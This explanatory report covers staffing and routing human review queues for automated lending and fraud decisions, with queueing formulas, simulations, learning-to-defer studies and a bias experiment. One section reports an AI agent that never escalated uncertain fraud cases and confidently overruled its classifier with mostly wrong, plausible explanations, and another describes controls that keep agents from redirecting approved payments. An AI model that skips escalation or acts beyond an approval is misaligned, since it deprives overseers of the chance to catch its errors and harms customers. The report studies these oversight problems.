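A firm can work out how long a case can wait for a reviewer by subtracting the time for the review and any other necessary steps from the deadline. For example, a Brazilian bank might want to finish 95% of its fraud reviews within the 30-minute limit. If 5% of reviews take longer than 16 minutes, the bank should start each one within about 14 minutes of the alert.

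With a 30-day deadline, a wait of an hour or even a day makes little difference. The team needs to close as many cases as arrive over several weeks, but it can let a queue build up on Monday and clear it on Thursday. The formulas below are most useful for payment holds, chat handovers and fast loan decisions, where a few minutes matter. The invented lender needs fast decisions for commercial reasons. Suppose it wants 90% of referred applications to wait no more than ten minutes for a reviewer.

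### Utilisation and Little's law

The arrival rate is the number of cases that enter the queue in a given period. The service time is how long one case occupies a reviewer, including phone calls and writing down the reasons. The lender's 60 cases an hour, at six minutes each, create six reviewer-hours of work every hour, so seven reviewers are 86% utilised.

Little's law, which the American operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, connects the length of a queue with the time cases spend in it:

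$$L = \lambda W$$

$L$ is the average number of cases in the queue, $\lambda$ (lambda) is the arrival rate, and $W$ is the average time each case spends there. If 60 applications arrive per hour and each waits 3.7 minutes, then on average 3.7 are waiting. The law holds for any pattern of arrivals and any order of work, as long as the queue doesn't keep growing over the period.

A firm can easily check its records of how long reviews take by dividing the usual number of open cases by the number that arrive each day. Suppose a bank receives 200 money-laundering alerts a day and usually has 3,000 open. The average alert then takes 15 days to close. If a management report gives an average of four days, it probably omits something, such as alerts that are still open or time spent waiting for a customer's documents.

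A firm can't use Little's law alone to predict how long the queue will be for a given number of reviewers. The firm also has to make assumptions about how irregularly cases arrive and how much review times vary.

### The Erlang C formula

The usual starting point is a formula that the Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang published in 1917 while working for the Copenhagen telephone company. It gives the probability that a new case finds every reviewer busy and has to wait:

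$$P_{wait} = \frac{\frac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\rho}}{\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!} + \frac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\rho}}$$

Here $c$ is the number of reviewers, $a$ is the amount of work in reviewer-hours per hour, and $\rho = a/c$ is utilisation. For the lender, $a = 6$ and $c = 7$. The numerator is 388.8 and the sum in the denominator is 244.6, so the probability is 388.8 / (244.6 + 388.8), or about 61%.

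If $\mu$ (mu) is the number of cases one reviewer can close in an hour, the mean wait is

$$W_q = \frac{P_{wait}}{c\mu - \lambda}$$

and the probability of waiting longer than a time $t$ is $P_{wait}\,e^{-(c\mu-\lambda)t}$. Both depend heavily on $c\mu - \lambda$, the team's spare capacity. The seven reviewers have ten cases an hour to spare, so the mean wait is 0.61 / 10 of an hour, or 3.7 minutes.

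| Referrals an hour | Mean wait, seven reviewers | Waiting over 10 minutes | Mean wait, eight reviewers | Waiting over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3.7 minutes | 12% | 1.1 minutes | 1% |
| 63 | 6.2 minutes | 22% | 1.5 minutes | 3% |
| 66 | 12.5 minutes | 43% | 2.2 minutes | 5% |
| 69 | 57 minutes | 81% | 3.3 minutes | 10% |
| 72 | No stable wait | – | 5.3 minutes | 18% |

With seven reviewers and 60 referrals an hour, 12% of applicants wait more than ten minutes, which narrowly misses the lender's target. An eighth reviewer cuts that share to about 1%. The extra reviewer helps far more at 69 referrals an hour, cutting the mean wait from 57 minutes to just over three.

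A rise from 60 to 69 referrals an hour is only 15%, and a small change in the model could cause it by moving the referral rate from 5% to 5.75%. The people who set the cut-offs may not know that they are also deciding whether the review team can cope. At 70 referrals an hour or more, the wait does not stabilise, and the queue keeps growing until referrals fall or review capacity rises.

The 57 minutes is a long-run average, and a queue this close to its limit takes a long time to settle. By a standard approximation, it would take about 280 hours of continuous working, compared with less than three hours at 60 referrals an hour. Waits might look tolerable in a two-day trial of the new cut-offs, but they would lengthen over the following weeks even with the same number of referrals.

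#### Large teams and split teams

At the same utilisation, waits are much shorter in a large team because one long case ties up a smaller share of the reviewers. With 600 referrals an hour and 70 reviewers, utilisation would again be 86%, but the mean wait would be under ten seconds. A fixed rule such as "keep reviewers 85% busy" therefore leaves a small team with too little spare capacity and a large team with more than it needs.

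Splitting a queue lengthens waits. Suppose the lender divides its 60 referrals an hour equally between specialists in self-employed applicants and specialists in everyone else. With four reviewers on each side, the mean wait is about three minutes, compared with 1.1 minutes if all eight shared one queue. With only seven reviewers, one side would have three people for 30 cases an hour and could never keep up. Specialisation can still be worthwhile if it makes reviews faster or more accurate by enough to outweigh the longer waits.

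### What the formula leaves out

Erlang C assumes that cases arrive independently at a constant average rate, that review times follow an exponential distribution, that all reviewers work at the same speed, and that every case waits until a reviewer takes it. None of these assumptions holds exactly for a lender. Some of the resulting errors are small, but daily peaks in arrivals can make the result useless.

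Suppose the lender's average of 60 referrals an hour consists of 90 an hour for four hours and 30 an hour for the next four. Seven reviewers fall behind by 20 cases an hour during the peak, so by the end of it 80 applications are waiting, and the last applicant to arrive waits well over an hour. Scheduling ten reviewers for the busy half and four for the quiet half takes the same number of paid hours and gives mean waits of about four and three minutes respectively. A firm should therefore apply the formula to each hour or half-hour separately and account for any cases left over from the previous period.

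Surges are harder to schedule for because nobody knows when they will come. Cases often arrive together for a shared reason: a new scam spreads, or the software suddenly can't read statements from one bank. If 40 extra applications enter the queue at once, seven reviewers with ten cases an hour to spare need four hours to catch up, while eight reviewers need two. A firm can cover this risk with trained staff from less urgent work, such as the weekly check of automatic refusals, if it has agreed beforehand who moves and what they put aside. (A failure of the whole system can cause a much larger surge, which a later section covers.)

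The average review time can also hide a few very long cases. If 95% of the lender's reviews take just over three minutes and the other 5% take an hour, the average is still six minutes, but the hour-long cases make up half of all the work. A common correction multiplies the Erlang C wait by $(1 + C^2)/2$, where $C^2$ is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their mean. $C^2$ is 1 under Erlang's assumption and about 4.3 here, so the wait rises from 3.7 minutes to nearly ten. The lender could give the hour-long cases to two or three separate reviewers if someone can recognise those cases quickly.

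Breaks, holidays, sickness, meetings and training reduce the number of people reviewing at any time. If these take up 30% of paid time, the lender needs ten people on the payroll to have seven reviewing. New reviewers also work slowly and take up their trainers' time, so a firm that hires in response to a surge may have less capacity for the first few weeks.

Repeat reviews are easy to miss because many systems count each application once. If 10% of applicants send another document and need a second six-minute review, the team handles 66 reviews an hour, and the mean wait is about 12 minutes, while the manager expects less than four. Timing every review of a file, not only the first, would reveal the difference.

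Abandonment, by contrast, makes Erlang C overstate the wait, because applicants who withdraw and chat customers who close the window shorten the queue for everyone else. An extension called Erlang A allows for this. But these shorter waits are not a success for the lender, because it has lost the business. An expiry default has a similar effect on the figures. An overloaded queue can stay the same length for months because cases keep expiring without a decision, so a manager who watches only the number of open cases would not notice the problem.

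A firm can correct the formula for one or two of these effects. When several occur together, and especially when cases expire or the system changes which cases it refers as the queue grows, simulation is the better tool. A program creates cases one by one, gives each an arrival time and a review time, which can come from the firm's own records, and follows them through the shifts, breaks and deadlines. But a simulation has many more settings than Erlang C, and a wrong setting may be hard to notice.

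### PixSim, a simulated fraud queue

Zeimarani and colleagues built PixSim, an open-source simulator released in September 2026, because Pix fraud is hard to reverse. In 2025, Brazil's recovery mechanism returned only 9% of the value that banks accepted as fraudulent, because criminals had usually already moved the money. In the simulation, a stolen payment typically leaves the receiving account within about three minutes.

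A full run has 1.08 million accounts and about 36 million transfers over 30 days. A machine-learning model scores each transfer using what the payer's bank could know at the time, such as the amount, the device and the age of the receiving account. The software then lets the transfer through, holds it for an analyst or blocks it. The model is trained on the first ten days and tested on the other 20. Those 20 days contain only about 1,900 fraudulent payments by victims, so the researchers repeated each main experiment with three to 20 different sets of random events.

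They fitted each of four settings to one statistic the central bank published for 2025, then froze the model. It recovered 9.6% of the contested value, close to the real 9.0%. It did worse for February to April 2026, when the rules had changed, recovering 11.4% against a real 14.2%. The researchers reported the gap and did not change the settings. These checks cover payments and recoveries but don't test the part of the model that matters most for staffing.

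#### The analyst queue

Held payments wait in a single queue, and analysts take the oldest first. The median review takes six minutes and the mean is about seven, but one in twenty takes more than 16. If a payment is still undecided when the hold ends, it goes through. The model holds enough payments to keep five analysts fully occupied, and the standard team has six.

The simulated analysts stop 85% of the account takeovers they review but only 55% of the scams in which a criminal talks the victim into paying, because the victim has authorised those payments herself. They also wrongly refuse 3% of legitimate payments.

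The review times and accuracy rates are assumptions, and Zeimarani and colleagues found no public source for either. These assumptions affect every staffing result. If real reviews took 50% longer, six analysts could do only the work that four do in the simulation.

#### Matching shifts to arrivals

When analysts were spread evenly over the day, 52% of held payments expired before anyone decided on them. When the researchers scheduled the same total hours in proportion to arrivals, 2% expired, and the share of the victims' money lost for good fell from 27% to 12%. The exact figures depend on the assumed review times, but the direction of the change follows from simple arithmetic, as in the lender's example of ten reviewers at the peak and four afterwards. A bank can probably act on this finding more safely than on the others.

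Those figures are for a fixed rule, which holds every payment above one score and blocks every payment above a higher one, however long the queue is. The researchers also tested a queue-aware rule, which requires a higher score to hold a payment when the queue is long. Under that rule, only 3% of alerts expired even when shifts were evenly spread, because the software sent analysts fewer cases when they were busy. Better scheduling also reduced losses under the queue-aware rule, from 27% to 22%, a smaller reduction than under the fixed rule.

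#### Shrinking the team

The researchers then cut the team from six analysts to three and left the model's settings unchanged. The table shows ten sets of random events for each team size.

| Analysts | Alerts expired, fixed rule | Alerts expired, queue-aware rule | Value lost, fixed rule | Value lost, queue-aware rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 1% | 13% | 22% |
| 5 | 19% | 1% | 18% | 22% |
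| 4 | 59% | 3% | 29% | 24% |
| 3 | 77% | 12% | 34% | 32% |

Under the fixed rule, losing one analyst raised the share of items that expired from 2% to 19%. The lender's waiting times jumped similarly near full utilisation.

The fixed rule lost much less money than the queue-aware rule with six analysts, but it had no clear advantage with three. Over 20 sets of random events, the two rules' losses with three analysts differed by less than one percentage point, well within the range of chance. The queue-aware rule appears better in the four-analyst row, but that result did not hold up when the researchers tested it on ten new sets, using a criterion for confirmation they had fixed beforehand.

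Only the fixed rule blocks payments without asking an analyst, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of queue awareness. The fixed rule's lead with a full team comes largely from those automatic blocks, which use no review time. A queue-aware rule that also blocked the highest-scoring payments might do better than either, but the researchers didn't test one.

The loss figures also make the fixed rule look better than it would be for a single bank. PixSim applies one rule to every bank in the country, so a stolen payment that gets past the victim's bank may be stopped when the criminal tries to forward it. A bank that adopts a rule by itself can't count on this. If we count only the money stopped at the victim's own payment, the fixed rule stops 57% with six analysts, against 52% for the queue-aware rule, but with three analysts it stops only 24%, against 40%. The case for a queue-aware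 rule is therefore stronger for one short-staffed bank than the main result suggests.

#### Overload and misleading figures

Three analysts facing the work of five should be able to review 60% of the alerts, yet under the fixed rule only 23% were decided in time. The order of work is one likely reason. In an overloaded queue, the oldest case is the one closest to its deadline, so an analyst who takes it may still be reading when the payment goes through. A bank could skip any case it can no longer finish in time, but it would then have to decide which cases to take instead, which the next section covers.

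The half-sized team also refused far fewer legitimate payments under the fixed rule, 127 in 20 days compared with 404. This was because the analysts reviewed fewer alerts and so had fewer chances to make a mistake, not because they had become more careful. A bank that judged its queue by the number of wrongly refused customers would see an improvement while most of its alerts were expiring.

More fraud can overwhelm a review team, just as having fewer analysts can. When the researchers doubled the amount of fraud and kept six analysts, the fixed rule's losses barely changed, but with five times as much fraud, no rule stopped more than 16% of the stolen value at the victim's payment. They did not test whether a larger team would have helped.

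A bank that wants to use PixSim for its own staffing would first have to replace the assumed review times and accuracy rates. It can measure the times from its case records if they separate active work from waiting. Accuracy is harder to measure, because a bank may never learn whether a payment that an analyst refused was really fraudulent. The bank should also set the expiry default to match the rule in force. If the bank rejects expired payments, a smaller team would let through less fraud than PixSim predicts and turn away many more honest customers.

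## Which cases should go to a person?

When a team can't review every case before its deadline, the firm has to choose which cases the reviewers read. It makes most of that choice in advance, when it sets the rule its system uses to refer cases. The invented lender's two cut-offs, for example, would have sent the plumber's application to the queue even on a day when nobody had time to open it.

### Six referral rules and their gaps

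A firm can use any of these rules alone or combine several.

| Referral rule | What reaches a person | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed score threshold | Cases with scores in a set band or above a set line | Errors with scores anywhere else |
| Model uncertainty | Cases where the estimate looks unreliable, for instance because several versions of the model disagree | Errors that all the versions share |
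| Value at risk | Large loans and payments | Many small losses, including payments a criminal has split to stay under the limit |
| Mandatory category | Types of case that law or policy names, such as closing an account | Errors in every other type |
| Customer request | Decisions that a customer contests | Errors she doesn't notice, and errors in her favour |
| Random sample | A fixed share of the cases the system decided alone | Most individual errors, because the sample is small |

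The most serious gap is confident errors, which are wrong decisions with scores that don't look uncertain. Suppose the lender's software drops a digit and reads the plumber's income as £3,100 when it is £31,000. The model's estimate for her is then far above the upper cut-off, so the system refuses her. Her loan is too small for a value rule to send it to a reviewer, and the estimate is too far from the cut-off to look uncertain. A reviewer will see her case only if she complains or it is picked in a random sample.

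An experiment by Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) gives an idea of how large this gap can be. They trained a model to flag fraudulent bank account applications in *FiFAR*, their synthetic dataset for testing how to divide fraud cases between people and software. With the threshold set to flag 5% of honest applicants, the model caught 57.9% of the frauds. About 1.1% of the applications in the dataset are fraudulent, so 10,000 applications would contain roughly 110 frauds. The model would send 64 of them to analysts, along with almost 500 honest applications. The other 46 would be approved without review, so even perfect analysts could not catch them.

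Referring "uncertain" cases can also waste a lot of time if the firm misreads the scores. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) scored simulated mobile-money transactions and treated scores between 0.2 and 0.8 as uncertain. That band held 103,165 transactions, about 8% of the test set, and only 184 were fraudulent. At six minutes a case, reviewers would spend 56 hours for each fraud in the band. Sharma had given the rare frauds extra weight in training, which pushes scores up, so a score of 0.5 did not mean an even chance of fraud. A firm should check what share of cases at each score turn out to be fraudulent before it decides which scores count as uncertain.

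When customers ask for a review, they expose some errors that the AI made with high confidence, but these are mostly wrong refusals. A borrower is unlikely to object at the time if she gets a loan she can't afford, and a criminal won't report his own fraudulent payment.

A random sample covers both kinds of error and shows how common they are. Suppose the lender's reviewers check two automatic refusals an hour, or 80 in a 40-hour week. If 3% of automatic refusals are wrong and reviewers recognise every error, they have a 91% chance of finding at least one that week. If only 1 in 1,000 is wrong, the chance falls to 8%. Random sampling is therefore a good way to detect widespread faults but a poor way to correct individual customers' decisions.

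In The Business Times, Wei You Pan suggests choosing cases by customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty. By these criteria, a rejected loan or a large transfer to a new recipient might need a person's judgement, while an agent that assembles documents within tight permissions might not. The criteria are sensible, but a firm needs to put them on one scale to decide whether a large, fairly safe payment should be reviewed before a small, doubtful one.

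### Ranking by value per minute

One such scale is the loss that a review can be expected to avoid. Suppose the system's proposal is wrong with probability $p$, and the error costs $L$ if nobody corrects it. A reviewer corrects a wrong proposal with probability $c$. She may also overturn a correct one, with probability $f$, at a cost of $H$. The expected saving from the review is

$$v = p\,c\,L - (1-p)\,f\,H$$

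If the system proposes to release a £400 payment with a 5% chance of being fraudulent, $p$ is 0.05 and $L$ is £400. PixSim's assumed accuracy rates are 85% for $c$ in account takeovers, 55% for $c$ in scams the victim authorised, and 3% for $f$. With these rates and a £10 cost for a wrong refusal, reviewing a possible takeover saves about £17 and reviewing a possible scam saves about £11. The payments are the same size and equally risky, but reviewing the takeover alert is worth more because the analyst is more likely to judge it correctly.

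The review also uses time that could go to another case. If it takes $t$ minutes, the firm can compare cases by $v/t$, the saving per minute. If a reviewer spends a minute on a case worth £1.50 a minute while one worth £2.50 a minute goes unread, the firm loses £1. The firm can keep swapping cases with a lower $v/t$ for unread ones with a higher $v/t$ until no swap helps. Reviewers are then working through the cases with the highest $v/t$ until time runs out.

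| Type of case | Saving per review | Review time | Saving per minute | Cases an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | £5 | 2 minutes | £2.50 | 60 |
| Medium | £12 | 6 minutes | £2.00 | 40 |
| Long | £30 | 20 minutes | £1.50 | 10 |

Suppose the invented lender's referrals had this mix instead of the usual 60 applications. Reviewing them all would take 560 minutes of reviewer time each hour, but seven reviewers have only 420. If the lender plans to use 360 of those minutes, for 86% utilisation, reviewers who follow the ranking can finish all the short and medium cases and save £780 an hour. They would review none of the long cases, even though those save the most per case, at £30 each. If they started with the long cases and then took the medium ones, at £12 each, they would save only about £620 an hour.

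The last type on the list also shows what more staff would be worth. Another 60 minutes of review would cover three long cases and save £90, so the lender gains from adding a reviewer as long as an hour of review costs less than that. (With whole cases, the ranking can leave a few minutes unused at the end, which matters little when there are many short ones.)

Deadlines change the ranking over time. An overloaded fraud team that skips payments it can no longer review in time should take the most valuable case it can still finish. PixSim's queue-aware rule is a crude version of this ranking, since it raises the threshold for review when review time is scarce.

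The ranking is only as accurate as its estimates, and errors in them affect some applicants more than others. The plumber's file takes longer to review than an employee's because her income varies. If most self-employed applicants' files take longer, they could wait indefinitely behind quicker cases. The ranking also depends on whose losses the firm counts. If $L$ includes only the lender's own money, wrongly refusing a sound borrower costs the lender a little lost interest, while the borrower may have to take a much more expensive loan elsewhere.

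#### Rights and reserved capacity

One objection to ranking every case by money is that a customer legally entitled to a human review has the same right over a £200 loan as over a £20,000 one. The lender can't refuse her a review because her case is worth too little per minute of review time. Nor can it skip cases in mandatory review categories for that reason.

The lender can set aside part of the team's time for these cases and rank only the others. In the earlier example, customers contested about 11 automatic decisions an hour. If the lender reserves 72 minutes of reviewer time an hour, the team can do 12 six-minute reviews, which it takes in order of arrival. That leaves 288 of the 360 planned minutes for ranked cases. Honouring the right at this staffing level costs £144 an hour in lost savings, because the team has to drop 12 medium cases.

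The reserve has to grow when requests increase. If a faulty model refuses hundreds of people in one morning, reviewers will have to take time from the ranked cases, or the lender will have to bring in more staff. On a quiet day, unused reserve time can go back to the ranked queue. The reserve should also cover a random sample of cases, mainly because the sample can reveal errors nobody suspected. The lender can't estimate that benefit case by case.

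### Learning when to hand over

Learning to defer means training a model to choose which cases to pass to a person, using data on how well people decide. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) traces the approach to a simpler idea from 1970, in which a model declines to decide when its confidence is low. But the person may do no better on those cases. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right about one application and a reviewer has 58%, while on another the model has 85% and the reviewer 97%. A rule based on confidence refers the first application, where the reviewer would be slightly worse, and leaves the second with the model.

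In 2018, David Madras and two colleagues proposed training a system on its combined errors:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_i \left[(1-s_i)\,\ell^{\,model}_i + s_i\left(\ell^{\,person}_i + \gamma\right)\right]$$

If the system keeps case $i$, $s_i$ is 0 and the total includes the model's error. If the system passes the case to a person, $s_i$ is 1 and the total includes the person's error plus a fixed penalty $\gamma$ for using their time. Two neural networks are trained together. One makes the decisions, and the other learns to send each case to either the deciding network or a person, depending on which is likely to do better. The deciding network can therefore specialise in the cases it keeps.

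Leitão and his co-authors, several of whom worked for the fraud-detection company Feedzai, point out that this specialisation makes the system fragile. If analysts are suddenly unavailable, the model has to decide the cases it never learned to handle. Its score on those cases is also useless as advice to the analysts who review them. Training the model requires a human decision on every past case, including the thousands that no analyst would normally see. Some methods for teams of analysts need every member's opinion on every case, which would divide the team's capacity by the number of analysts.

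Capacity causes a more basic problem. If one analyst is better than everyone else, a system that looks at each case separately will send her all of them. Suppose Ana is right on 95% of easy cases and 90% of hard ones, while Ben is right on 93% and 60%. Each has time for one case, and the team has one easy case and one hard one. If Ana takes the easy case because it arrived first, the expected number of correct decisions is 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55. If she takes the hard one, it is 0.90 + 0.93 = 1.83, because her advantage over Ben is 30 percentage points on hard cases and only 2 on easy ones.

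### DeCCaF: assigning a whole batch

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, built a method called DeCCaF that makes this choice for a whole batch of cases. It has three parts:

1. A classifier estimates the probability that each application is fraudulent.
2. A second model estimates how likely each analyst is to decide each case correctly. It needs only one analyst's decision per past case, because a single model covers the whole team and takes the analyst's identity as an input.
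3. A solver assigns the cases.

If $p_{i,a}$ is the estimated probability that option $a$ gives the right answer on case $i$, the solver finds the assignment that maximises

$$\sum_i \sum_a p_{i,a}\,A_{i,a}$$

Every case must go to exactly one option: automatic approval, automatic refusal or one of the analysts. $A_{i,a}$ is 1 if case $i$ goes to option $a$ and 0 otherwise. Each analyst has a limit on how many cases she gets in the batch. The researchers weighted each training case by the cost of getting it wrong.

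The limits apply when the solver runs, so a manager can change them each morning without retraining anything. The researchers found no significant improvement from giving the solver more than 60 seconds. Sixty seconds is quick enough for loan applications, and probably for a half-hour payment hold.

#### The experiments

The researchers used a million synthetic account applications modelled on real ones and nine simulated analysts. The alert system flagged either 5% or 15% of honest applicants, and a wrong refusal was weighted at 1.1%, 5.7% or 28.5% of a missed fraud, which gave six scenarios. They ran each scenario 25 times with different training data and analyst limits. Each analyst, and the classifier, received roughly a tenth of the alerts.

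The table shows the cost per 100 alerts, counting a missed fraud as 1. "One-vs-all" is an earlier method that models each analyst separately and assigns each case to the highest-scoring analyst who still has capacity.

| Honest applicants flagged | Cost of a wrong refusal | Classifier alone | Random assignment | One-vs-all | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.011 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
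| 5% | 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.011 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

DeCCaF had the lowest average cost in every scenario. The reported average saving of 8.4% is about the size of its lead over one-vs-all. The lead was statistically clear in five scenarios. In the top row, DeCCaF beat random assignment in only 56% of the runs, which could easily be chance. When wrong refusals had the lowest cost, the model of the analysts' accuracy also ranked their likely errors worse than chance.

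Much of the improvement over the classifier came from having analysts look at the alerts at all. In the second row, random assignment cut the cost from 4.58 to 4.0, and DeCCaF cut it further to 3.4. A firm that assigns cases at random could therefore gain something from better matching, but it shouldn't expect matching to make up for a badly chosen alert threshold, because frauds that the alert system lets through never reach DeCCaF.

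DeCCaF also sets each analyst's capacity as a number of cases, although a real team is limited by time. An analyst with a limit of 70 could get 70 quick files or 70 very long ones. A firm could instead limit the total estimated review time, which would bring the method closer to ranking by value per minute.

Giving a good analyst all the hard cases can be the better assignment, but it raises her error rate. A manager who compares raw error rates may then conclude that a colleague with easier cases is the stronger reviewer. Alves and his co-authors suggest periodically giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases. Those cases allow a fair comparison between analysts and supply fresh data for retraining.

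#### When simpler referral wins

The earlier FiFAR experiments, run by some of the same researchers, gave less support for modelling individual analysts. The dataset contains the decisions of 50 synthetic analysts, and the researchers tested three ways of assigning cases in 300 scenarios. Batches held 250 or 5,000 cases, people could review up to 20% or 50% of them, and in some scenarios half the analysts were absent.

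The simplest method automatically refused the top-scoring 5% of cases, sent the next-highest to randomly chosen analysts and accepted the rest. With the full pool of analysts, the total cost of errors was 746 to 768, compared with 918 for the model alone. The two methods that predicted each analyst's mistakes did worse, at 765 to 790. Alves and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few frauds to show which analysts tended to miss them.

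The result depended on the type of analyst. Some of the synthetic analysts relied on only a few facts about each case, some leaned heavily on the model's score, and some were especially likely to wrongly refuse older applicants. When a team consisted entirely of one of these types, the method that optimised the whole batch did better than random assignment, probably because such analysts are easier to predict. It again did worse than random assignment with a team of standard analysts, whose errors depended on more factors. A bank can't know in advance which type its staff resemble, so it should test any such method against random assignment before paying for it.

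Both methods wrongly refused applicants aged 50 and over more often than younger applicants, but the gap was somewhat smaller under the batch method, which cost more. In the full pool with up to half the cases going to people, the wrong-refusal rate for applicants under 50 was about 29% of the older group's rate under random assignment and about 36% under the batch method, still very far from equal treatment.

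### Fatigue, synthetic analysts and missing outcomes

DeCCaF's estimate of an analyst's accuracy stays the same all day. FALCON, another learning-to-defer method, lets the estimate depend on how much work the person has already done. Suppose Ana is right on 95% of her first 40 cases and 85% of the ones after that, while Ben stays at 90% throughout. A system with fixed estimates would keep ranking Ana above Ben, while one that accounts for fatigue would rank Ben higher after Ana's fortieth case. To account for fatigue, a firm would have to measure how its own reviewers' accuracy changes over a shift, and it could mistake errors on hard cases that arrive late in the day for signs of fatigue.

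Such experiments rely on synthetic analysts because hardly any public datasets record several people's decisions on the same cases. FiFAR and the DeCCaF tests both simulated an analyst by taking the true answer for each application and flipping it with a probability that varied smoothly with facts such as the applicant's details and the model's score. Real analysts phone customers, learn from recent scams and copy one another's habits. They may be harder to predict than the synthetic ones, or they may have stable specialities that these formulas don't capture. The FiFAR paper says that a real system would need data from real experts.

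The experiments also assume that someone eventually learns the right answer for every case, but lenders learn it only for the loans they approve. If a reviewer refuses the plumber, nobody finds out whether she would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A reviewer who refused everybody would have no bad loans on record, so a system trained on those records might rate him the best reviewer on the team.

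The lender can still compare reviewers in part. If two reviewers each approve 60% of similar applications, and 4% of the first reviewer's loans go bad compared with 7% of the second's, the first has probably chosen better. This comparison stops working once the system matches cases to people, because the reviewers no longer receive similar cases. Assigning some cases at random would fix that. To learn whether refused applicants would have repaid, the lender would have to approve a few of them anyway and accept some losses, and it should do so only where the loan looks affordable for the borrower.

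### Agents that investigate and agents that act

An AI agent can gather evidence before a case reaches a person, and might settle some cases itself. Sharma tested this on 60 of the simulated transactions with uncertain scores, half of them fraudulent. The agent could look up the transaction, the classifier's score and the main reasons for it, the accounts' other connections, and similar past cases. It then had to answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate" and give its reasons in writing.

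The agent was right in 39 of 60 cases (65.0%). Treating every classifier score of 0.5 or more as fraud was right in 43 (71.7%). The agent overruled the classifier eight times, always changing "fraud" to "not fraud", and six of those changes were mistakes. It usually gave a coherent explanation based on the transaction's similarity to a legitimate one.

The agent's lower score could be due to chance, since there were only eight disagreements. The agent ran on Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, so a current model might do better. The cases were split evenly between fraud and legitimate, whereas most alerts in a real queue are false positives. An agent inclined to answer "not fraud" would look more accurate there while still letting frauds through.

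The more useful finding for a review queue is that the agent never chose to escalate. After seeing the results, Sharma designed a separate rule and tried it on the same cases. It sent a case to a person if the agent disagreed with a classifier score of at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. The rule escalated only two cases, both of them agent errors, so it took very little of reviewers' time. But 19 of the remaining 58 decisions were wrong and still went through automatically. The rule could not catch cases where the agent and the classifier were both wrong.

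#### SAFR's checkpoint before an action

If an agent can't be relied on to ask for help, something outside it has to decide when a person steps in. That is the approach of Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a framework that MAS published on 3 July 2026 with financial institutions and technology companies. According to Fintech News Singapore, it covers agents that take actions such as starting payments or approving credit. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) says that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation.

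Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components. Before an agent acts, it submits a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. An identity check matches the agent to a register. A controls repository holds the institution's own rules, and a disposition engine compares the proposed action with them. An audit log then records the result in a way that reveals later tampering.

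The engine can deny an action, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically, or allow it but flag it for monitoring. Suppose a bank lets a registered agent refund card customers up to £100 and requires approval above that. The engine executes a £60 refund, sends a £900 refund to the review queue, and denies any request from an unregistered agent. If the agent proposes 500 refunds an hour and 3% of them exceed £100, reviewers get 15 more cases an hour.

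An approval also has to apply only to the transaction the reviewer saw. According to PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break*, some companies now tie each approval to the exact amount, recipient and account, outside the agent's control. Otherwise a reviewer could approve a £900 refund to one account and the agent could send it to another.

Customers' own agents are harder to check because the bank may not know what the customer told them to do. In a speech on 19 November, MAS managing director Chia Der Jiun announced a common "know your agent" protocol as part of SAFR's next phase. A bank would use it to learn whom an agent represents, what authority it has and how reliable it is, according to The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*. The bank could then refer only the payments that exceed a customer's instructions,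 rather than having to guess from the amount and the recipient.

A checkpoint like this can still miss errors that an agent makes with high confidence, because an agent that wrongly closes a fraud alert may be properly registered and acting within its authority. A bank could add Sharma's disagreement rule, which would catch some of these cases, and use the audit log to randomly sample the actions that no person reviewed.

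## Do reviewers catch the system's errors, and what procedure helps them?

A good referral rule sends wrong decisions to a reviewer, who then has to notice the errors. In experiments and bank records, professionals have let biased advice sway them, overruled good advice and disagreed widely about the same cases. They have also improved on a model's results, mainly for borrowers the model had little data on. A review procedure can build on that strength, but researchers have tested few of its steps separately.

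### Advice that reviewers knew to be biased

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) tested whether professionals correct a discriminatory AI system. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Half made lending decisions and half made hiring decisions.

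The applicants were 528 members of the public who had already completed two tasks. In the lending task, each received 100 units of experimental currency, which grew to 300, and chose how much to return to the lender. The researchers trained two kinds of model on the results. The "fair" model used age, education, income and an interview score, and the "generic" model also used gender and nationality.

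Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third had no AI, a third saw the fair model's grades and a third saw the generic model's. The researchers told them which model they had and warned that relying on the generic model could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic, including gender, had affected the grade.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared when they used the fair model. When they used the generic model, which strongly favoured men and mildly favoured Germans, their choices disadvantaged women and Italians, despite the warning and the explanation on the screen.

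Yet the professionals did not follow the models closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they gave the fair model no more weight than the generic one. Most would have earned more by always following either model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion (a tendency to discount software's advice) rather than automation bias. But even advice with little influence can disadvantage a group over many decisions if it is always biased in the same direction.

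The German and Italian professionals also tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and this preference affected their choices about as much with AI as without it. A reviewer who overrides a model may therefore be correcting its bias or adding their own.

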